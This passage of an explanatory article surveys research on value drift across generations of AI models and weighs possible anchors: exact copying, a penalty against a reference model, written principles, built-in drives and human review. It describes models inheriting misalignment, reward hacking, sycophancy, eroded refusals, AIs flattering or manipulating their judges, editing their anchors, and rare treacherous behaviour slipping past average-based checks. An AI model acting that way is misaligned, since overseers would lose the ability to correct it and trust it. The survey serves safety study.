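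A successor that developers pretrain from new random weights doesn't share its predecessor's starting point, so it should be largely unaffected by hidden traces in the predecessor's text, though it can still learn whatever the text openly expresses. The risk from hidden traces is greater when developers make several versions of one pretrained model and use one version to train another, because those versions share a starting point.

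Reading the training text may not be enough to detect misalignment passed from one model to another. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model bad habits and then had it score text that a student model wrote. The student became misaligned even though the teacher supplied no text, and more so than when it trained on text the teacher had written. But its good behavior was easy to restore, either by training it on good examples from almost any single subject and type of task or by having it learn from a well-behaved teacher.

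### When training on a model's own output helps

The effect of training a model on its own output depends on the behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, gave models various faults and then trained them on their own answers, usually after selecting or revising the answers to make them more consistent. Reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, became less common in 63% of runs. Broad misconduct that had developed from bad advice on a narrow subject became less common in 72%. But agreement with users' wrong answers became less common in only 25%, and in most runs it got worse.

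Africa and Mani suggest that a fault survives this training if it takes a consistent form. The flattering answers all followed nearly the same template, whereas the loopholes varied widely. They ran only one round, so the study can't show whether the gains would last. Refusals weakened slightly in almost every run they checked, even where other behavior improved.

The choice of cue also affects the result. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, used self-distillation with a cue about refusing harmful requests and a permanent teacher. Qwen3 14B's average safety score rose from 79.6% to 99.2% and its reasoning barely changed, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.6% to 6.6%. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found that a similar method acts mainly on the early words where a model begins to comply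 or refuse, which is also where progressive misalignment did its damage. However, according to *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026), giving the teacher a written set of safety principles as a cue pushes it toward answers that are too short and cautious.

Stated values have proved more stable than refusals. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in all six models' prompts and persisted even in a run of more than 100 revisions. But the study measured only the text of the prompts, not the models' behavior. The weights never changed, so each model's revisions all came from the same prior, which may be why the values lasted.

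A model can become less safe even when its weights don't change, though. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming work. With access to those strategies, it refused 54% of harmful coding requests, down from 99%. They also tracked models that retrained themselves on coding problems they had written, and found that safety declined gradually over 200 steps. This second setup is closer to how developers might use self-training, since it involved no harmful requests or odd cues. But these models had not been through the usual safety training, so they had less trained safe behavior to lose.

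*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared successive releases of commercial models and found that attempts to provoke harmful answers succeeded more often with newer GPT and Claude models, and less often with newer Qwen and Pixtral models. Developers change so much between releases that this comparison can't show whether, or how much, training on earlier models' output contributed.

### Whether an inborn motive would have stopped it

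A human parallel would be a person who at first refuses to do harm, then gives in by small steps, each time treating the latest step as normal. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s come close to this. Volunteers believed they were giving another man electric shocks, each 15 volts stronger than the last. In the best-known version, with the man in another room, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to 450 volts.

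Many participants in Milgram's obedience experiments sweated, trembled and protested, so they clearly felt something, but most continued anyway. More people refused when the victim was closer. When he sat in the same room, 40% continued to the end, and when they had to hold his hand on the shock plate, 30% did. This fits Byrnes's account of sympathy, and it suggests that sympathy would do little to restrain someone answering written requests from strangers.

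Each of Milgram's volunteers arrived with ordinary human reactions, whatever the one before had done, whereas each new round of recursive self-distillation starts from the model altered in the previous round. An inborn motive might therefore fail to stop one person's decline but still keep decline from building up over generations. The nearest equivalent in the self-distillation experiment was the original model, and compliance did not rise when it remained the teacher.

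## Substitutes for an inborn anchor

In the self-distillation experiment, keeping the original model as the teacher prevented the decline in safety. Other possible fixed influences on an AI lineage are exact copying, a penalty for departing from a reference model, written principles, built-in drives and fresh human judgement. Nobody has published a test of any of them over many generations of leading models, so the case for each rests mostly on reasoning and small experiments.

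### Exact copying

Unlike a parent passing values to a child, a computer can copy a file exactly. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give this as one reason advanced AI could keep an institution's values stable for millions of years or longer. They argue that such stability is possible, but don't claim that it is likely or desirable.

The technique is called error correction. A computer stores each bit (a 0 or a 1) in three places and regularly resets all three to whatever the majority hold. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of flipping between resets. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies flip, and the chance of that is

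3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With five copies, at least three must flip to cause an error, and the chance of that falls to about 0.00001. Each extra pair of copies makes an error about 30 times less likely.

Real computer memory is far more reliable than this. Answering a reader's question, one of the three researchers assumed that a bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping on any day and that the computer resets its copies daily. A single copy of a bit would have a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years unchanged. With three copies of each bit, a petabyte of data (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) would pick up one or two million errors in that time. With five copies, the chance of no errors would be 99.99%.

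Keeping the whole set in five places, to guard against earthquakes and careless deletion, brings the total to 25 times the original storage. The reader worried that a civilisation using 96% of its storage this way would lose out to less careful rivals. The researcher replied that only a few crucial files would need such protection.

In the drift equation, exact copying removes the noise instead of adding a pull. A lineage with no noise and no steady push stays where it started, even if *a* is 0.

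However, this works only while each generation is the same model as the last. A successor usually has a new design, perhaps with more weights in a different arrangement. Its bits don't correspond to particular bits in the old model, so they can't be checked by majority vote. Somebody has to judge whether the new model has the old one's values.

Suppose three copies of the old model vote on that question, and each misjudges 1% of successors. If their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, as with the bits. But exact copies given the same evidence tend to misjudge the same successors. The majority would then be wrong 1% of the time, however many copies voted.

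A commenter on *AGI and Lock-In* imagined a civilisation committed to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds an argument for a design that seems to produce twice as much. The argument is wrong, but all the civilisation's AIs share the flaw in reasoning that makes it convincing, so they all accept it. The civilisation now pursues something else, even though every stored file is intact. One of the researchers suggested repeating the reasoning under many different conditions and having many different people and AIs review it. A civilisation could also forbid its AIs to think about ethics at all, which the researcher considered a bad idea.

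Under the post *The Control Problem*, one person proposed that a well-aligned AI could give its successor enough error correction to keep it uncorrupted until the end of the universe. A critic replied that this gives error-correcting codes a "magical quality". The critic is right about redesigned successors, because a code can confirm that a file is unchanged but not that a different file will produce the same behavior.

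Today's language models store their values in the same weights as their knowledge and skills, so developers have no separate file of values to move from one design to the next. Even a separate file might not preserve the values, because "protect people" would change in meaning if the new design had a different idea of what counts as a person.

When exact copying works, it preserves bad values as well as good ones. Formation Research, a group that studies how values could become locked in, warns that digital systems could preserve values almost perfectly. North Korea's regime has changed somewhat with each new leader, despite trying to stay the same, whereas a digital ruler would not age or need an heir. The group's suggested remedies include adding random errors to the ruler's weights, restarting it regularly and designing it to wear out. Random errors would also make the system worse at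 useful work, and a system that could redesign itself might remove any of these features.

### A penalty for leaving a reference model

Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning often have it maximise

average reward − *β* × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

KL is the measure of mismatch used in the self-distillation experiments, and *β* sets the size of the penalty per unit of mismatch. The penalty compares the probabilities two models assign to the same text, so it can work even when their designs differ, as long as both divide text into the same tokens.

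Everything depends on which model serves as the reference. Let one number stand for a model's values. The first model is at 0, but the reward is highest at 10. If the reward and the penalty both depend on squared distance, training looks for the *x* that maximises

−(*x* − 10)² − *β*(*x* − *r*)²

where *r* is the reference model's value. The answer is *x* = (10 + *βr*) ÷ (1 + *β*). The table shows where each generation ends up when *β* is 4.

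| Generation | First model is always the reference | Previous model is the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 2 | 8.9 |
| 30 | 2 | 10 |

If the reward later stopped favouring any value, the lineage in the middle column would return to 0, and the one in the right-hand column would stay where it was. The penalty is therefore an anchor only if the reference never changes. Raising *β* from 4 to 9 halves the displacement in the middle column. In the right-hand column, it only delays the drift, and the lineage passes 9 in its 22nd generation instead of its 11th.

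The penalty for differing from a permanent reference applies to every kind of difference, so a successor that is much better at mathematics is penalized for its better answers as well as for any change in its values. As a lineage becomes more capable, its developers have more reason to lower the penalty's weight, *β*, or adopt a newer reference.

The penalty is also an average, so a model could become treacherous in rare situations while barely increasing it. Suppose a new model matches the reference except in one conversation in 100,000, where it does something that the reference would do one time in a million. The mismatch in that conversation is large, about 13.8, but it adds only 0.00014 to the average.

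Another option is to measure the distance from the first model and stop when it gets too large. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, did this with Qwen3 8B on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful answering. The model attempted each task up to 20 times, and feedback on each attempt went into the prompt for the next. The researchers scored drift as

0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

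Each term compares the latest answers with the first model's. For example, the meaning term is 0 when two answers have the same numerical representation and rises toward 1 as the representations point in opposite directions. Using the first model's answers as the baseline, rather than the previous model's, helps detect change that builds up over many small steps. The process stopped if the total passed a threshold (0.44 in the main results), which the researchers had set using 18 practice tasks.

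Average drift was between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three subjects. Quality scores rose by 18.3% in programming and 16.8% in mathematics, but only 3.8% in truthfulness. Drift mostly rose in the first few cycles and then levelled off.

These results provide little evidence about value drift in a lineage, because every attempt came from the same model with unchanged weights. The score also counts improvement as drift, because a corrected answer differs from the wrong answer it replaces. Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same process without safeguards, so they can't show that the safeguards kept drift low. They also report conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled before the limit, 91.5% in one passage and 27.5% in another.

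An alarm of this kind does not correct the model either, so someone still has to restore an earlier version. If the first model was already misaligned, staying close to it preserves the misalignment.

### Written principles

Written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution, could in principle be an anchor, because their wording does not depend on the previous model.

People can keep a text and change what it requires. The US Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that this wording allowed states to execute people for murders they had committed at 16 or 17, and in 2005 it held that the same wording did not. The meaning of "honest" can drift in the same way when each model grades its successor.

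Some principles leave less room for interpretation than others. In Sahoo and colleagues' experiment, the model never broke the programming rules, which covered things a computer can check, such as whether the code is valid or uses a forbidden library. The rules for truthful answers included bans on making things up and on overconfidence, and the model broke them 170 times, with 91 cases of fabrication. Sahoo and colleagues add that many ethical principles are hard to state as explicit rules, and that the standards of whoever checks them may also drift. The principles that matter most for value drift are mostly hard to state in this way.

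Two things could keep the meaning of such principles stable. A successor that first learns from human writing learns how people use the word "honest" and can compare the principles with that usage. Developers can also keep a permanent collection of difficult cases that people have already decided, and test each new model on it. These tests would reveal changes in how models interpret familiar situations, but they could not settle situations that the collection's creators never imagined.

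The developer can easily correct a mistake in the wording by editing the text, and anyone can compare the two versions. A mistaken interpretation is much harder to find because it exists only in a model's weights and shows only in the model's behavior.

### Built-in drives

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants AI to have something closer to an inborn motive. In August 2025 he called on companies to give their models "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expects any capable AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

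Hinton also answers the worry that an AI might remove the instinct. He says most caring AIs would not want to, "because they don't want us to die". Similarly, a mother would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her child, because she cares now about what would happen to the child afterwards.

This argument covers only deliberate removal by a system that foresees the result, not a concern that weakens by accident as each successor learns it slightly differently. It also applies only to "most" AIs, so some would still remove the instinct, and their successors would have no reason to put it back. Hinton now seems less sure. In October 2026 he questioned whether a protective drive would last in systems that can change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

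Parental love is a sensible motive to choose, because parents' wish to be near their young children returned so strongly on the kibbutz. But even human parental love is not unconditional. Mothers in many societies have abandoned babies when the mothers lacked food or help.

Critics doubt that a machine could have such an instinct. The philosopher Paul Thagard argues that maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. The Irish technology site TechCentral.ie agrees, adding that machines can at best simulate caring and that simulated care may not last when incentives change. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems* quotes researchers who also agree with Thagard but see a further problem, which is that a machine simulates emotion strategically.

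An anchor needs something that keeps scoring outcomes and steering what the system learns. A program can do that without hormones, so the chemistry may not matter. The point about incentives is harder to answer, because present models learn caring behaviour from examples, and further training can change it. In September 2026, Hinton himself said of current systems that "their main concern is not our well-being" but whatever goal people give them (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

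Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Hinton that developers should hard-wire simple guardrails, according to the online publication illuminem. His examples were "submission to humans", "empathy" and basic rules such as not running people over. The proposal leaves open how to write "empathy" as code.

Byrnes tries to answer that question in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). He imagines an AI that learns throughout its life, as a brain does, and whose programmers can write any reward function they like. He would give it versions of the drives that make people care about others' happiness and want their approval. He would leave out the pleasure people take in an enemy's pain, perhaps by fixing the switch between "friend" and "enemy" at "friend".

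The reward function would need a way to recognise human feelings. Byrnes favours letting the AI watch a lot of video, then finding and labelling the concepts it has learned that correspond to human emotions. Detectors for faces and speech would ensure that the AI applied these concepts to people. The AI would get approval through conversations with people and, unlike parents of teenagers, the programmers could choose whose approval it wanted.

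Byrnes warns against copying the human drives unchanged. An AI with only sympathy might maximise pleasure by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. The wish for approval should counter this by making the AI proud of following norms and respecting people's wishes. But people may behave well partly because they could get caught, and a vastly more powerful AI would have little reason to worry about getting caught. If it simply wanted admiration, it might brainwash people into admiring it.

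His tentative solution is to base the AI's pride on a different motive, a dislike of being confused. He thinks this can grow into pride in finding the truth and telling people about it, even when they don't want to hear it, and he believes it did in his own case. He calls this his favourite plan, but he expects it to fail, and every alternative he can think of seems worse to him.

Part of his pessimism comes from what he calls the value drift dilemma. If developers do not lock in any values, such as the belief that torture is bad, nobody can predict what values the AI will have after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they lock some in, they prevent moral growth and make the AI brittle when the world changes.

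Programmers face a related dilemma over whether to keep updating the AI from new labels, which define what the reward function treats as good. If they continue, inventions will eventually create situations where the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. If they stop, the AI's understanding will change until the old labels no longer mean what they once did. For example, an AI that learned to care about "people" before anyone could copy a human mind into a computer might later count such copies as people, or exclude them, for reasons its programmers never considered.

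Byrnes leans toward letting an AI's values keep updating rather than locking them, mainly because the human world already works that way. He hopes the AI would use foresight to protect the values it cares about. Like Hinton's argument, this relies on the anchored system wanting to keep its anchor. Byrnes expects that a design that worked at all would still work after the AI modified itself or built successors, but says he has not thought about this very carefully.

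A built-in drive anchors a lineage only if every successor runs the same reward function. A successor that learned to imitate its predecessor's kindness would have the behaviour without the drive.

### Fresh human judgement

People could instead judge each new model before it helps make the next one. This would not require a stored or written standard. The judges' inborn motives do not come from the AI lineage, so those motives would in effect anchor the lineage's values too.

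The pull then depends on how much of the judging people do and how well they do it. Byrnes expects that an AI will flatter people if it wants their immediate approval and manipulate them if it wants their eventual approval. He also thinks seeming honest is easier for an AI to learn than being honest, because people react in the moment to how it comes across. His point about labels applies here too, since even sincere judges will eventually face situations that their past judgements do not fit.

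The judges may also change. People who use an AI every day can pick up its opinions, and then they judge its successor by standards that it helped to form. Let *x* be the AI's values and *h* the judges':

next *x* = *x* + *a*(*h* − *x*)

next *h* = *h* + *b*(*x* − *h*)

Suppose the AI starts at 10 and the judges at 0. If the judges' influence *a* is 0.2 and the AI's influence *b* is 0.05, they meet at 2. If the influences are equal, they meet at 5, and the judges approve of an AI they would once have rejected.

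If inborn motives kept pulling the judges back to 0, they would eventually pull the AI back too. But companies release new models every few months, while a human generation takes about 25 years. A correction that relied on children forming their own judgments afresh would come dozens of models later, and those children would themselves have grown up with AI.

Human judgement is also slow and expensive. Sahoo and colleagues recommend that people review a self-improving system's records every 10 to 20 cycles. They accept that the need for human evaluation limits how far their method can scale, and that oversight may fail altogether with very capable or deceptive systems. People also can't judge work they don't understand, so their influence will shrink as models take on harder tasks.

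### Who can alter the anchor, and what a mistake costs

The table compares the five substitutes with inborn human drives.

| Anchor | Can the anchored system alter it? | Cost if it holds a mistake in place |
|---|---|---|
| Inborn human drives | Barely, until people can edit genes safely | High, though laws and teaching can limit the harm |
| Exact copies | Yes, if it controls the storage | Very high, because the mistake never fades |
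| First model as reference | Yes, if it runs the training | High, because training keeps restoring the first model's faults |
| Written principles | It can change their meaning by interpreting them | Low for wording, higher for an unnoticed misreading |
| Built-in drives | Yes, if it can edit its code or design its successor | High, because every copy has the same faulty drive |
| Fresh human judgement | Indirectly, by influencing the judges | Low if people notice, high if they all share a prejudice |

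People's inborn drives have stayed in place largely because nobody could alter them. Every substitute is either a file or a human decision, and an AI that trains its own successor may be able to edit the files and influence the decisions. Developers can keep the reference model, the principles and the reward function on machines the lineage can't access. This would stop an AI from changing them directly, but not from persuading the people in charge to change them.

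A mistake in an AI lineage's reward function or reference model would affect every copy at once, leaving no unaffected copies to restrain the others. Inborn human drives, by contrast, vary from person to person, so someone born with little sympathy usually lives among people who have more and can restrain them.

Putting an anchor out of everyone's reach would protect it from the AI, but would also prevent people from correcting it. Human judgement is the easiest of the five to correct, but the models it is supposed to judge can also influence it.

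Fixing less in place can reduce the harm from a mistake, much as inborn biases fix only part of a zebra finch's song. Developers could try to anchor only an AI's willingness to let people inspect, correct and replace it, which researchers call corrigibility. Formation Research favours corrigibility because people could then end a harmful lock-in by changing the system's goals. Byrnes ranks it below his truth-seeking design, partly because he expects an AI that wants to be a helpful assistant to tell people what they want to hear.
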